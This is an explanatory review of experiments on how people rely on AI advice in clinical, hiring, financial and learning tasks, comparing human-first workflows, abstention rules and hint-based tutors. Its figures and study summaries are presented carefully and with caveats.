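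Among people who saw the AI's suggestion immediately, enjoying thinking did not protect against the AI's mistakes. The half who enjoyed thinking more copied its wrong ingredient 77% of the time, compared with 50% for the half who enjoyed it less. However, the two halves were almost equally unlikely to find the right ingredient. Those who enjoyed thinking less copied less mainly because they made more mistakes of their own.

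If the difference is real, a hospital that introduced forcing for all its staff could see fewer copied mistakes on average but a wider gap in accuracy between staff who enjoy thinking and those who don't. In the meal task, the half of participants who enjoyed thinking more were already more accurate, finding the right ingredient in 67% of meals compared with 44% for the other half. They also liked forcing less, and their trust in the AI fell from 3.89 to 3.56, while the other half's trust did not change. Buçinca and colleagues therefore suggest stricter forcing for people less inclined to think hard, because these people seem willing to accept it.

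That could backfire, because people who are less accurate by themselves have more to gain from a correct recommendation and so may lose more if a design makes them less likely to follow it. In the lower half, the share of meals with both choices right was 25% with immediate suggestions and 21% with forcing. The difference was not statistically significant, but it gives no reason to expect that a stricter version would help. The researchers' other suggestion, to use forcing only on the few cases where it is likely to improve the decision, would at least limit any harm.

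### Radiologists who read the X-ray first

Specialists might respond differently, because they have more reason to trust their first answer. Fogliato, Chappidi and colleagues studied 19 veterinary radiologists employed by Mars, a pet healthcare company, in *Who Goes First?* (2022). Each radiologist checked 40 X-rays of dogs for 33 possible findings. The AI gave its confidence in every finding and flagged those at 60% or above. Eleven radiologists saw this information from the start. The other eight saw it only after recording their own answers, which they could then revise.

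Radiologists who saw the AI's output from the start reported 71% of the findings it flagged, compared with 65% for those who answered first. This difference is only weak evidence (p = 0.07), but the researchers also compared findings just above and just below the 60% cut-off for flagging. Among radiologists who saw the output immediately, the share of findings they reported rose from 20% just below the cut-off to 48% just above it. Among those who answered first, it rose from 25% to 40%. The second group hardly ever changed an answer after seeing the output, so most of its 15-point rise must reflect differences between the findings themselves. Subtracting those 15 points from the first group's 28-point rise leaves 13 points, which is a better estimate of the flag's influence.

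The flags had little influence on findings that needed urgent care. Radiologists reported 67% of these when they saw the flags immediately and 65% when they answered first. For less urgent findings, the figures were 76% and 65%. Fogliato and colleagues suggest that the radiologists put more effort into the urgent findings. The researchers chose this comparison only after seeing the results, so the result needs confirming.

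Overall accuracy was 91% for radiologists who saw the AI first, 90% for those who answered first and 94% for the AI alone. Only 7% of the findings were present, so someone who reported nothing would have scored 93%. On findings where radiologists usually agree, those who saw the AI first were more accurate than those who answered first when the AI was right (96% compared with 94%), but less accurate when it was wrong (62% compared with 66%).

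The radiologists who answered first changed only 70 of their 10,560 answers. They revised about 5% of the answers that conflicted with the AI, and the published figures suggest that most of the conflicting answers they kept were wrong. At the end, they still disagreed with the AI on 11% of findings, and the AI's accuracy was 4 points higher. Each finding was either present or absent, so either the radiologist or the AI was right in every disagreement. The AI was therefore right in about two-thirds of them, at least as judged by the majority vote of the experts who had labelled the images.

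Answering first did not take longer, with both groups averaging just over three minutes per image. But the radiologists who answered first found the AI less useful, and when they disagreed with it they were less likely to want a colleague's opinion.

### Less anchoring, more attachment

Having people decide before they see the recommendation can reduce their anchoring on the machine, as designers intend. It can also make them more attached to their own first answer, because changing it means reopening a decision they thought they had finished. These two effects are easy to confuse. According to Fogliato and colleagues, people resist changing their first answer because they have already put effort into it, dislike contradicting themselves and look for evidence that they were right. People also tend to feel more regret after reversing a decision, even when the reversal leads to a better result.

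Suppose a doctor diagnoses 100 skin lesions. She would be right about 70 on her own, and the tool is right about 80. The table shows how many of her final diagnoses are correct if she sees the recommendation immediately, if she answers first and stays open to changing her mind, and if she answers first and becomes attached to her answer. The numbers are invented.

| Her own answer | Tool's answer | Lesions | Correct if she sees the recommendation immediately | Correct if she answers first and stays open | Correct if she answers first and is attached |
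|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | 60 | 60 | 60 | 60 |
| Right | Wrong | 10 | 4 | 8 | 9 |
| Wrong | Right | 20 | 15 | 15 | 4 |
| Wrong | Wrong (same mistake) | 10 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| **Total** | | **100** | **79** | **83** | **73** |

If she stays open, answering first protects four correct diagnoses and loses none. Her over-reliance falls from 80% to 60%, and her under-reliance stays at about 6%. If she becomes attached to her first answer, answering first protects one more correct diagnosis, but she rejects the tool's advice on 16 of the 20 lesions where it could have corrected her. Her over-reliance falls to 55%, and her under-reliance rises to 20%. A researcher who measured only over-reliance would choose this workflow, even though it produced the most wrong diagnoses.

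The veterinary radiologists seldom revised their judgments, much like a doctor attached to a first answer, but there are other possible reasons. They had 33 findings to go back through for each image, and only about half of the AI's flags were correct, so they may have had good reason to doubt it.

To separate attachment from reduced anchoring, researchers could have one group study each case and write down an answer before seeing the recommendation, have a second group study it for just as long without writing anything, and show a third group the recommendation immediately. If the first group were less willing than the second to accept correct advice, the cause would be committing to an answer, not the time spent thinking. Buçinca's experiment came close to this design because one group recorded an answer first and another waited 30 seconds without recording one. But it had too few people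 in each condition to detect a modest difference.

### AI as a first or second opinion

Doctors did not appear to resist advice as strongly in the trial reported in *From Tool to Teammate* (Everett, Bunning and colleagues, 2025). Seventy physicians worked on written diagnostic cases with a customised version of GPT-4. The AI gave its opinion before the physician's own assessment in one workflow and after it in the other. In both, the AI then wrote a synthesis of the two opinions, pointing out where they agreed and disagreed and commenting on the differences.

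Physicians scored 85% when the AI's opinion came first and 82% when it came second, compared with 75% using conventional resources. The two workflows did not differ significantly from each other or from the AI alone. The trial's registration, as listed by Veeva, has no third group that worked without AI throughout. The 75% may therefore come from the answers physicians in the second workflow gave before they had access to the AI. If so, seeing the AI's opinion raised their scores by about 7 points, which means many of them revised their answers.

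The synthesis may explain why the physicians were more willing than the radiologists to revise their judgments. A physician who reads where she and the AI disagree, with comments on the reasons, knows what to reconsider. The radiologists had only flags and confidence scores. But the tasks, AI systems and participants also differed, and the trial did not compare its workflows with and without a synthesis.

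The small difference between the workflows also doesn't show that order is unimportant. Answering first should help most when the AI is wrong. On cases the AI usually gets right, answering first would have a small benefit even if it protected people well from the AI's mistakes, and a trial with 70 physicians could easily miss it. A better test would plant mistakes in the AI's opinion and compare the two orders on those cases.

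### When people have already seen the AI's answer

Hiding the answer is less practical when the AI produces a long document, since few people will write their own version before reading the AI's. Designers can instead interrupt people while they review the document. Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues (2026) tested this with 214 people who reviewed an AI's plan and draft for each of five writing tasks, such as summarising a news article. Three of the plans contained a deliberate error, such as a missing step, which carried over into the draft.

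Participants first rated how ready the work was. One group then identified an assumption behind a step in the plan, another considered what would happen if the most important step changed or failed, a third did both, and a fourth did neither. Everyone then rated the work again and wrote feedback. The researchers checked whether the feedback identified the error.

Ghosh and colleagues conclude that the question about assumptions reduced over-reliance most effectively. People who answered it had the lowest rate of missed errors, but the difference was significant only in comparison with people who answered the "what if" question, not with people who answered no question. The experiment therefore shows that the choice of question matters, but not that asking one is better than asking none.

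An additional analysis in the paper makes the result harder to interpret. After adjusting for differences between participants and tasks, it gives an accuracy of 33% for the assumptions group, 52% for the group with no question and 58% for the "what if" group, which reverses the unadjusted order. It also reverses the comparison between tasks. The researchers may have mistakenly modelled wrong answers instead of right ones, in which case the analysis would support their conclusion, but the paper describes the figures as accuracy.

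A simpler approach is to warn people that the AI makes mistakes. Kupfer, Prassl and colleagues (2023), in *Check the box!*, asked 93 people, most of them students, to choose the best five of ten job applicants for each of two positions. A dashboard rated the applicants, but for each position it overrated two and underrated one. Participants could find these errors only by opening the applicants' details. Some received basic instructions, some were also told to check for errors, and some were told that they were legally responsible for the decision and would have to justify it.

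Warning people about errors led them to check more on some measures. For the first position, they opened an average of 15.2 pages of detailed information, compared with 8.3 for people with basic instructions. But they did not choose significantly better applicants. They averaged 4.39 correct selections out of five for each position, while people with basic instructions averaged 4.10 for the first and 4.46 for the second. Telling people they were responsible had no significant effect on checking or accuracy.

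The task may have been too easy to show a benefit, since every group averaged more than four correct selections. People who opened more of the detailed pages chose better applicants (r = 0.49 for the first position and 0.34 for the second), but they may have been more conscientious or better at the task. The warning also made people more satisfied with their decisions. They rated the quality of their choices at 4.26 out of 5, compared with 3.72 for people given basic instructions, although their choices were not significantly better.

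Kupfer and colleagues cite an earlier hiring study that varied when people saw an automated ranking, though their own study did not vary when people saw the ratings. In the earlier study, people who saw the ranking before they could read about the candidates were less satisfied with their decisions and felt less capable than people who read about the candidates first. Recruiters might therefore welcome a human-first workflow, even though the radiologists found the AI less useful when they had to answer before seeing it.

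## How do people respond when a tool advises on some cases and abstains on others?

A human-first workflow delays the recommendation on every case, including the many that the tool gets right. A tool that abstains gives its recommendation immediately on some cases and none on the rest, with the aim of keeping most of the good advice and removing most of the bad.

### How a tool decides when to abstain

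The simplest rule has three steps:

1. The tool estimates how likely its answer is to be right. It can use the model's own probability or, as in the Gemini fact-checking experiment, the share of repeated runs that agree.
2. It compares this estimate with a cutoff that the designer has chosen.
3. If the estimate reaches the cutoff, the tool shows its recommendation. Otherwise it shows nothing, or a message such as "No advice on this case".

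A higher cutoff makes the advice more accurate but leaves more cases without any. Suppose a tool diagnoses 100 lesions and gets 80 right (the numbers are invented):

| Tool's confidence | Lesions | Right diagnoses |
|---|---|---|
| 90% or more | 40 | 38 |
| 75–89% | 30 | 25 |
| 60–74% | 20 | 13 |
| Below 60% | 10 | 4 |

Two doctors use this tool. At every level of confidence, a family doctor working alone would get half the lesions right and a skin specialist would get 80% right. If both follow all the advice they receive and otherwise decide as they would alone, the results are:

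| Cutoff | Lesions with advice (coverage) | Accuracy of the advice | Family doctor's correct diagnoses | Specialist's correct diagnoses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100 | 80% | 80 | 80 |
| 60% | 90 | 84% | 81 | 84 |
| 75% | 70 | 90% | 78 | 87 |
| 90% | 40 | 95% | 68 | 86 |

The best cutoff is 60% for the family doctor and 75% for the specialist. On the 20 lesions in the 60–74% band, the tool gets 13 right, more than the family doctor's 10 but fewer than the specialist's 16.

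Real doctors do not always follow advice, so a designer would also need to know how much right advice helps each user (G) and how much wrong advice harms her (H). The earlier break-even formula, p > H ÷ (G + H), then gives the cutoff. A user who seldom makes mistakes alone has little to gain from advice, so she needs a high cutoff.

*Role of Human-AI Interaction in Selective Prediction* (Bondi, Koster and colleagues, 2021) describes a rule of this kind for software that checks whether wildlife-camera photographs contain an animal. The model scores each photograph from 0 (empty) to 1 (animal), and the software defers to a person if the score falls between two limits. The researchers chose limits that made the model and volunteers accurate together while deferring only about 1% of the photographs. The model was right on 97.8% of the photographs it kept and 57.7% of those it deferred.

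The prediction of combined accuracy used labels from volunteers who had worked without the AI. Like the table above, it assumes that people judge a case the same way whether a tool has abstained on it or they have no tool at all.

### What do people infer from silence?

Bondi and colleagues tested that assumption on 198 online participants. Each judged 80 photographs that the model had deferred, and the message attached to the photographs varied. The paper reports accuracy for the first two messages below, and the last two figures follow from its other averages.

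| Message with the photograph | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 58.4% |
| The AI deferred | 61.9% |
| The AI's prediction | about 56.5% |
| The AI deferred, and its prediction | about 59% |

People did best when they knew that the AI had deferred but did not see its prediction. The researchers suspect that participants took the deferral as a sign that the photograph was difficult and concentrated harder, but they did not record how long people spent on each one.

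The prediction did harm partly because the researchers had chosen photographs on which the model was right only half the time. Seeing only the prediction raised accuracy by 5.1 points when it was right and lowered it by 8.7 points when it was wrong. By the break-even formula, showing the prediction would have helped overall if the model had been right on more than about 63% of the photographs. The result supports hiding predictions that a rule has identified as poor, but Bondi and colleagues doubt that the result will hold for other datasets or for experts.

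A later experiment with clinicians found a drawback. In *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall*, Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2025) asked 259 clinicians to treat patients with acute respiratory failure. Pneumonia, heart failure and chronic lung disease can each cause it, alone or together, and each needs a different treatment. The tool scored the three causes separately, so it could advise on two and abstain on the third.

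All the clinicians treated three patients without AI and then six with it. Some saw every score, while others saw the message "the model defers to you" in place of the scores that the researchers had selected for withholding. The researchers used the patients' known diagnoses to select all the wrong scores and a few right ones, so the selection was far more accurate than a real tool's could be. The table covers only treatment decisions involving the selected scores.

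| | No AI | Scores shown | Scores withheld |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct decisions | 62% | 50% | 55% |
| Unneeded treatments given, as a share of cases not needing them | 40% | 55% | 41% |
| Needed treatments missed, as a share of cases needing them | 31% | 41% | 42% |

Withholding the scores prevented the increase in unneeded treatments but not the increase in missed ones. Overall accuracy with abstention was not significantly lower than without AI, but the increase in missed treatments was significant.

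Before starting, clinicians in the abstention group had to confirm that the AI "may or may not believe the patient has the condition". Some may still have taken an abstention to mean "no disease", much as people do when software leaves part of a scan unmarked. Jabbour and colleagues also suggest that the visible scores made the other causes come to mind more easily. Researchers could distinguish between these explanations by withholding all three scores for some patients. If clinicians then missed no more treatments than they did without AI, the visible scores would be the more likely explanation.

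A stricter evidence threshold does not explain the result well, because clinicians who demanded more evidence should also have given fewer unneeded treatments. Clinicians always saw the patients without AI first, so tiredness could explain some of the later misses, which rose by about the same amount in both groups.

The rise was 13 points among clinicians who had never used a decision-support tool at work and 2 points among those who had. This comparison was exploratory, and the experienced group also included more physicians and more older clinicians. If experience explains the difference, practice with a tool that abstains might reduce the problem.

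Both experiments labelled the AI's abstentions, but unlabelled silence is more ambiguous. In *Controlling Proactive Multimodal AI* (2026), 16 people used an assistant that chose when to speak. Some first took its silence for a delay or thought it was waiting for a question. They recognised the silence as a decision only after seeing a record of the assistant's choices.

### Advising only when the person needs it

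Unlike a confidence cutoff, the rule that Noti and Chen trained in *Learning When to Advise Human Decision Makers* (2022) takes account of what the person already thinks. Their 1,096 online participants each read descriptions of 50 criminal defendants and estimated the chance that each defendant would violate the terms of pretrial release. After each estimate, the rule used the case details, the participant's estimate and an algorithm's estimate to determine whether to show the participant the algorithm's estimate. Noti and Chen had trained the rule on 6,250 earlier human estimates, each labeled by whether the algorithm had come closer to the actual outcome.

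The researchers compared this learned rule with never giving advice, always giving it, and giving it at random. They also tested perfect timing, which is impossible in practice because it requires knowing the outcome. The Brier scores below are 1 minus the paper's quadratic scores.

| When people saw advice | Brier score (lower is better) | False alarms | Missed violations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never | 0.281 | 53% | 36% |
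| Always | 0.230 | 38% | 42% |
| At random | 0.245 | 39% | 44% |
| Under the learned rule | 0.219 | 23% | 51% |
| With perfect timing | 0.175 | 20% | 38% |

The learned rule showed advice for 37% of estimates, and people using it scored significantly better than people who always saw advice. People shown advice at random scored worse than those who always saw it, so the benefit came from the timing of the advice and not from showing less of it.

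However, people using the learned rule classed 51% of the defendants who broke their terms as low-risk. The rule's training may explain this. Suppose a defendant's true risk is 40%, the algorithm estimates 40%, and a participant estimates 10%. Six times in ten, the defendant keeps the terms, so the participant's estimate is closer. A rule trained to predict whose estimate will be closer would therefore withhold the advice. But the participant's expected Brier score is 0.33, and adopting the algorithm's estimate would improve it to 0.24. A better rule would also estimate how much the advice is likely to help.

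The experiment also could not show how people react when the tool withholds advice on a case, because the participant's first estimate then automatically became final. This design prevents the problem that Jabbour and colleagues found, but people must answer every case before they know whether they will get advice.

Selective advice seems to have preserved some of people's own judgment. The algorithm never predicted a risk of zero, and people who always saw its predictions almost never did either. Under the learned rule, participants still predicted zero for 11.0% of defendants, about as often as people without advice. Those predictions were more accurate than their predictions on average.

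### When people must justify leaving a recommendation

A doctor may follow a recommendation she doubts because she fears blame if she overrules it and turns out to be wrong. McLaughlin and Spiess (2022), in *Algorithmic Assistance with Recommendation-Dependent Preferences*, built a mathematical model of this pressure. In the lesion example, let C be the cost of an unnecessary biopsy and M the cost of missing a melanoma. A doctor who wants to keep the expected cost as low as possible orders a biopsy when:

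Probability of melanoma > C ÷ (C + M)

If C is 1 and M is 4, she orders one above 20%. Now suppose the tool recommends a biopsy, and missing a melanoma against its advice would cost her a further D in complaints or regret. Her rule becomes:

Probability of melanoma > C ÷ (C + M + D)

If D is 5, her threshold falls to 10%. She then orders biopsies for patients whose risk she puts between 10% and 20% after considering the tool's information. Her beliefs about these patients have not changed, but the recommendation has become a default she is reluctant to depart from. In some versions of the model, this distortion makes giving any recommendation worse than giving none.

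An "I don't know" message gives the doctor no default recommendation to depart from. It also tells her that the tool's risk estimate is in the middle range, which she couldn't learn from a tool limited to "biopsy" or "no biopsy". If the tool normally shows a percentage, withholding the middle ones loses information, so it helps only when relieving the pressure to follow a default outweighs that loss.

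McLaughlin and Spiess prove that if the tool can give a neutral message, some rule will do at least as well as the better of the person alone and the tool alone. The proof assumes that people interpret the message correctly and feel no extra pressure after it. The missed treatments in the respiratory experiment are a reason to doubt that clinicians would always interpret it correctly. A hospital could reduce the pressure by protecting doctors who record a good reason for overruling the tool.

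In a later paper, *Designing Algorithmic Recommendations to Achieve Human–AI Complementarity* (2024), the same researchers tested several recommendation algorithms in a hiring game of 25 decisions. The most successful one was designed on the assumption that people would follow advice only when they were uncertain. Its users outperformed both unaided people and the best algorithm alone. Like Noti and Chen's result, this supports designing advice around the mistakes people make without it.

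### Does occasional silence make people more willing to accept advice?

Participants in Noti and Chen's experiment adopted the algorithm's exact answer 74% of the time when a learned rule chose which cases to advise on, compared with 31% when they saw advice on every case. When the cases were chosen at random, the figure was still 68%, so better selection of cases cannot explain most of the difference. Within the random group, people who received less advice also accepted a larger share of it, which Noti and Chen call a "scarcity effect".

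Wolczynski, Liel and colleagues (2026), in *The Differential Effects of AI Abstention on Advice Acceptance*, found that how abstention affects people's acceptance of later advice depends on how expert they think they are. They analysed data from 455 online participants who each made eight financial choices, such as picking a credit card or a retirement plan. Participants chose an option, saw the AI's response and could then change their answer. For about half of them, the AI displayed "No advice available" on two of the middle four choices. The other participants received advice on every choice. Everyone received advice on the last two choices, where the researchers measured how often people switched to the recommended option.

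| Participants | AI had always advised | AI had sometimes abstained |
|---|---|---|
| Self-rated experts (top 30%) | 38.2% | 53.3% |
| Everyone else | 73.4% | 68.1% |

The effect of abstention differed significantly between self-rated experts and other participants (p = 0.016), though the fall among the others was not significant on its own in the main model. Participants' actual accuracy did not predict how they responded to abstention, so confidence in their own skill seems to have mattered more than skill.

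Wolczynski and colleagues attribute the rise to mental burden. Confident people have to keep reconciling the AI's advice with their own views, and they get a rest when it abstains. On a five-point scale, self-rated experts reported a burden of 2.14 with abstention and 2.64 without it, while the others reported 2.81 either way.

Lower burden explains only a small part of the result. The researchers estimate that it accounts for 2.3 percentage points of the roughly 15-point difference in experts' acceptance. They report almost no remaining effect of abstention after accounting for burden, but they estimated a single remaining effect for all participants, so a rise among experts and a fall among the others could have cancelled out. Participants also rated their burden only after making all their choices.

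Abstention may have kept experts from becoming less receptive to advice, rather than making them more receptive. Among experts whose first answer was wrong, acceptance of advice fell from 56.7% to 41.4% when the AI kept advising and rose slightly, from 60.6% to 67.2%, when it sometimes abstained. These figures come from an exploratory analysis of only 182 answers. Constant advice also meant more suggestions to switch, sometimes from one good option to another, which could have irritated experts, but the researchers found no evidence that experts who faced more disagreement from the AI accepted less advice.

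The AI abstained at random, although participants had read that it would advise when its input was "judged to be beneficial". Its advice was always right, so accepting it could never make an answer worse, and the study cannot show whether selective tools also make people accept bad advice. Greater acceptance would be harmful if self-rated experts became equally ready to follow an AI's mistakes.

Even then, a good abstention rule could reduce the number of mistakes people copy. In the earlier example of a tool that diagnoses 100 lesions, a doctor who always receives advice might follow half of the 20 wrong diagnoses, or 10. With a cutoff of 75%, the tool gives only 7 wrong diagnoses, so she would copy fewer mistakes even if she followed all of them. With a cutoff of 60%, it gives 14, and she would copy more than 10 if she followed over 71% of them. Abstentions that are unrelated to the tool's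 accuracy offer less protection. If the tool abstained on 30 lesions at random, she would still see about 14 wrong diagnoses, and the advice would be no more accurate than before.

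## What happens when a chat assistant or tutor gives questions or hints instead of answers?

A chat assistant that withholds its answer can still offer a hint, a relevant fact or a question on every case, whereas a tool that abstains gives the person no help on the cases it skips. Good teachers withhold answers in this way because they want students to solve the next problem alone. Most experiments on decision support end when the person decides, so they don't show what people learn or how they react when they ask for an answer and don't get one.

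### Explanations that leave the last step to the reader

Gajos and Mamykina (2022), in *Do People Engage Cognitively with AI?*, tested whether people learn from an AI's help with small decisions about food. Participants saw pictures of two meals and chose the one with more fat, protein, fibre or carbohydrate. Each question depended on a single fact, such as that avocados are a significant source of fat. Participants met each fact three times: once before any help, once with help and once afterwards. Comparing the first and last answers shows how much they learned:

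If the score rose: learning = (last score − first score) ÷ (1 − first score)

If the score fell: learning = (last score − first score) ÷ first score

Someone who goes from 50% to 75% has a learning score of 0.5, because she has closed half the gap to a perfect score. The researchers calculated the immediate benefit the same way, using the questions people answered with help.

Each of the three experiments used a different kind of AI help. All participants also answered some questions without AI. After answering some of these, they learned only whether they were right, and after others they also read a short explanation.

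| AI help | Immediate benefit | Learning | Learning with "right" or "wrong" only | Learning with an explanation after answering |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recommendation and explanation | 0.341 | 0.206 | 0.189 | 0.325 |
| Own answer first, then recommendation and explanation | 0.391 | 0.121 | 0.157 | 0.354 |
| Explanation only | 0.422 | 0.342 | 0.138 | 0.320 |

All three kinds of help improved the decision at hand. Only the explanation without a recommendation taught people significantly more than hearing whether they were right, and this result held in a repeat of the experiment with new participants. People who answered first showed no measurable learning, although answering first reduces over-reliance in some experiments. Gajos and Mamykina suggest that these people may have accepted or rejected the recommended answer without working through the explanation.

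The three kinds of help were tested in separate experiments with different participants, so the paper has no direct test of one against another. A rough calculation from the published statistics suggests that the gap is unlikely to be due to chance. The layout may have contributed to the gap, since green arrows pointed to the explanation in the third experiment and to the recommended answer in the other two.

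The AI was also always right, although the researchers told participants that it was sometimes wrong. If an explanation had contained a mistake, the people who learned most from it might have learned the mistake too.

Participants had to make only a very small inference themselves. If the question is which meal has more fat and the hint is that avocados are fatty, a person only has to spot the avocado. People who saw evidence about house prices without the prediction had a much harder inference to make, and many ignored the evidence. Withholding the answer probably helps people learn only when they can work it out from the hint.

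In the last row of the table, people learned about as much from the AI's explanation as from an explanation they read after answering alone. With the AI's explanation, they also made better decisions while they learned. People who enjoy effortful thinking learned more from the AI's explanation than others did (0.388 compared with 0.255).

### Hints in a mathematics class

Later performance matters more to schools than to people choosing between meals. *Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning* (Bastani, Bastani and colleagues, 2024) reports an experiment with nearly 1,000 students at a large high school in Turkey. According to PsyPost's *Unrestricted generative AI harms high school math learning*, the experiment took place in about fifty classrooms in the autumn of 2023, and its four 90-minute sessions covered about 15% of the semester's mathematics.

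One group practised with GPT Base, which worked much like ordinary ChatGPT. Another used GPT Tutor, which included input from teachers and gave hints rather than answers, according to Knowledge at Wharton. A third group had only textbooks and notes. KQED's *Kids Who Use ChatGPT as a Study Assistant Do Worse on Tests* reports how the two AI groups compared with the third.

| | Correct practice problems | Later test without AI |
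|---|---|---|
| GPT Base | 48% more | 17% lower |
| GPT Tutor | 127% more | About the same |

Bastani and colleagues conclude that students used the plain chatbot as a "crutch" during practice and then did worse without it. A teacher who saw only the practice scores would have thought both chatbots were working very well.

The hints prevented most of the harm, but they did not make students better at mathematics than students with a textbook. GPT Tutor more than doubled the number of practice problems students got right, but this gain did not carry over to the test.

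Unlike GPT Base, GPT Tutor both withheld answers and had input from teachers, so the experiment can't show how much of the difference in students' results came from withholding answers. The teachers' input may have made GPT Tutor's help more accurate or better suited to the lesson. That might also explain the puzzling finding that students solved more practice problems with GPT Tutor than with GPT Base, even though only GPT Base would give them the answer.

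### What happens when the help disappears

In *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance*, Liu, Christian and colleagues (2026) found a similar loss in adults after only a few minutes of using AI. They ran three online experiments with 1,222 people, two on fractions and one on reading comprehension. Some participants could consult GPT-5 in a sidebar. In the fraction experiments, the researchers had already given it each problem and its solution, so a participant could type "answer?" and copy the reply. The sidebar then disappeared without warning, and everyone did three more problems alone. They could skip any problem, and there was no penalty for wrong answers.

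| Experiment | Solved, after AI help | Solved, never had AI | Skipped, after AI help | Skipped, never had AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fractions 1 | 57% | 74% | 20% | 11% |
| Fractions 2 | 71% | 77% | 10% | 7% |
| Reading | 76% | 89% | 8% | 1% |

People who had used AI solved significantly fewer problems in every experiment. They skipped significantly more problems in the first and third experiments, but not in the second (p = 0.239).

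The second experiment gives the better estimate for fractions. In the first, the researchers excluded anyone who solved fewer than three of the 12 practice problems. This removed 26% of the people without AI but only 3% of those with it, because weak participants with AI could pass by copying its answers. The exclusions left the AI group with more people who were bad at fractions. Liu and colleagues recognised the problem, so in the second experiment they used a test taken before the AI help. The difference in problems solved shrank from 17 points to 6.

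Part of that difference may come from missed practice rather than damage. While one group copied answers, the other worked through 11 problems and saw the correct solution after each mistake. Skipping is also an imperfect measure of persistence, because a person who has no idea how to solve a problem has more reason to skip it than one who can solve it, although Liu and colleagues treat skipping as independent of ability because wrong answers carried no penalty.

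None of the three experiments assigned people to receive hints, but in the second, the researchers asked participants how they had used the AI. The scores before AI help in this table are calculated from the published averages.

| How people used the AI | Share of AI group | Solved before AI help | Solved after | Skipped after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mainly for answers | 61% | 76% | 65% | 13% |
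| For hints or clarification | 27% | 71% | 76% | 5% |
| Not at all | 12% | 78% | 89% | 7% |
| Never had AI | – | 76% | 77% | 7% |

People who asked for hints did about as well afterwards as people who never had AI, which matches the result for GPT Tutor. They did significantly better than people who asked for answers, despite starting slightly behind them.

But these people chose hints for themselves, so their results may be due more to who they were than to the hints. The people who ignored the AI practised alone, as the control group did, and started at about the same level, but they scored 12 points higher at the end. If keenness can produce a gap that large without any difference in help, it could also produce the 11-point gap between the people who wanted hints and those who wanted answers.

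Liu and colleagues tested people immediately, so their study doesn't show whether the effect lasts even a day. Rani, Danry and colleagues (2025), in *Dialogues with AI Reduce Beliefs in Misinformation*, followed 67 people for a month. Participants judged whether news headlines with images were real or AI-generated, then discussed them with a chatbot that presented evidence and tried to persuade them of the right answer. Their accuracy rose by an average of 21% with the chatbot. But when they judged new items alone after the conversations, their accuracy was 15.3% lower in the fourth week than at the start.

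That decline appeared only in the tests that followed a conversation with the chatbot. When participants judged items alone at the start of a session, their accuracy did not change significantly over the month. So they learned nothing measurable from the chatbot, but it is less clear that they lost a skill. They may have been tired by the end of a session, or still waiting for the chatbot to tell them the answer.

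### Turning an explanation into a question

Valdemar Danry, one of the researchers on a month-long study, says in MIT News' *Consequences of relying on AI for accurate news* that AIs that "tell" are more likely to make people reliant, while those that "ask" are better at getting them to learn. The study tested only a chatbot that tells. The evidence for asking comes from an earlier experiment, reported in *Don't Just Tell Me, Ask Me* (Danry, Pataranutaporn and colleagues, 2023).

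In that experiment, 204 people judged whether statements about divisive social issues were logically valid. Some had no help, some read an AI's explanation, and some saw the same kind of information phrased as a question. For the statement "Crime rose after the new mayor took office, so her policies caused it," the explanation might be that one event following another does not show that the first caused the second. The question might be "If crime rose after the mayor took office, does it follow that her policies caused it?"

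People who saw questions were significantly better at recognising flawed statements than people who saw explanations or nothing. According to MIT Media Lab's *AI Systems that Use Questioning to Improve Critical Thinking*, the questions also made people want to check other sources before deciding.

People who judge flawed statements more accurately after being asked a question have not necessarily reasoned better. They may have taken "does it follow?" as a hint that it doesn't, and become more likely to reject any statement, valid or flawed. Results for valid statements would show whether this happened.

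The question also depended on the AI's classification of the statement, which was always correct in this experiment. An AI that misjudged a sound argument could ask a question that leads people to doubt it. People could see the questions while they judged, so the experiment shows that questions can help people judge the statement on the screen, but not that they would keep asking such questions on their own.

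### Feedback on a person's own plan

Adults who ask for advice usually want to make a decision rather than learn a subject. *AI, Help Me Think—but for Myself* (Reicherts, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) compared two assistants for people choosing investments. RecommendAI suggested which funds to buy or sell. ExtendAI asked users to write a plan, then inserted comments on topics such as risk and diversification. The researchers instructed ExtendAI not to recommend particular funds, though it occasionally mentioned some as alternatives.

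Twenty-one people, most of them experienced investors, used two assistants, RecommendAI and ExtendAI, to manage an imaginary portfolio for a cautious 40-year-old. Eleven preferred RecommendAI and ten preferred ExtendAI. The split was more even than in experiments that gave simple tasks to paid online workers, who tend to prefer whichever design takes less effort.

| | RecommendAI | ExtendAI |
|---|---|---|
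| Time on the decision | 8.6 minutes | 17.5 minutes |
| Felt they gained new insights | 67% | 52% |
| Found it helpful | 71% | 81% |
| Confident in the decision | 86% | 67% |
| Satisfied after seeing the result | 43% | 67% |

People who liked ExtendAI said it gave them more control and made them reflect. One participant admitted to following RecommendAI "without thinking too much about it". Participants complained that ExtendAI's comments were too general and that writing out a plan was tedious. One person read the feedback and still did not know what to do instead.

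Some participants also defended their plans against the feedback, much as people do when they have to answer before seeing a recommendation. One realised afterwards that he had been looking for sentences that confirmed his strategy. Another said investors with a strong belief treat contrary comments as noise. ExtendAI seemed most useful to people who were still undecided.

The data hardly support Reicherts and colleagues' conclusion that ExtendAI led to slightly better decisions. Portfolios gained an average of 3.0 countries with ExtendAI and 2.3 with RecommendAI, while the spread across industries improved slightly more with RecommendAI. The variation between people was much larger than either difference, and the researchers ran no significance tests because the study was exploratory. With RecommendAI, twice as many people were confident beforehand as were satisfied afterwards. This is weak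 evidence that a recommendation can reassure people more than it should, because the study had only 21 participants and the market results were invented.

### What OpenAI says ChatGPT should do

People also turn to ChatGPT for life advice, coaching and support, according to OpenAI's *Helping people when they need it most* (2025). In *What we're optimizing ChatGPT for*, published on 4 August 2025, OpenAI said that if someone asks "Should I break up with my boyfriend?", ChatGPT should not give an answer. It should ask questions and weigh pros and cons, which OpenAI calls "guiding—not deciding". The company said this behaviour for high-stakes personal decisions would arrive soon.

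The statement contains no evidence that people make better decisions this way. The experiments above are a poor substitute because researchers can score answers to fraction problems but can't mark a decision to break up as correct. They could instead ask people months later whether they stand by their decision and whether they felt it was their own.

Caution about answering is still justified. ChatGPT has only a few paragraphs describing one side of the relationship, written by someone who may be upset that evening. A confident verdict based on so little information would often be unjustified, regardless of its effect on her independence.

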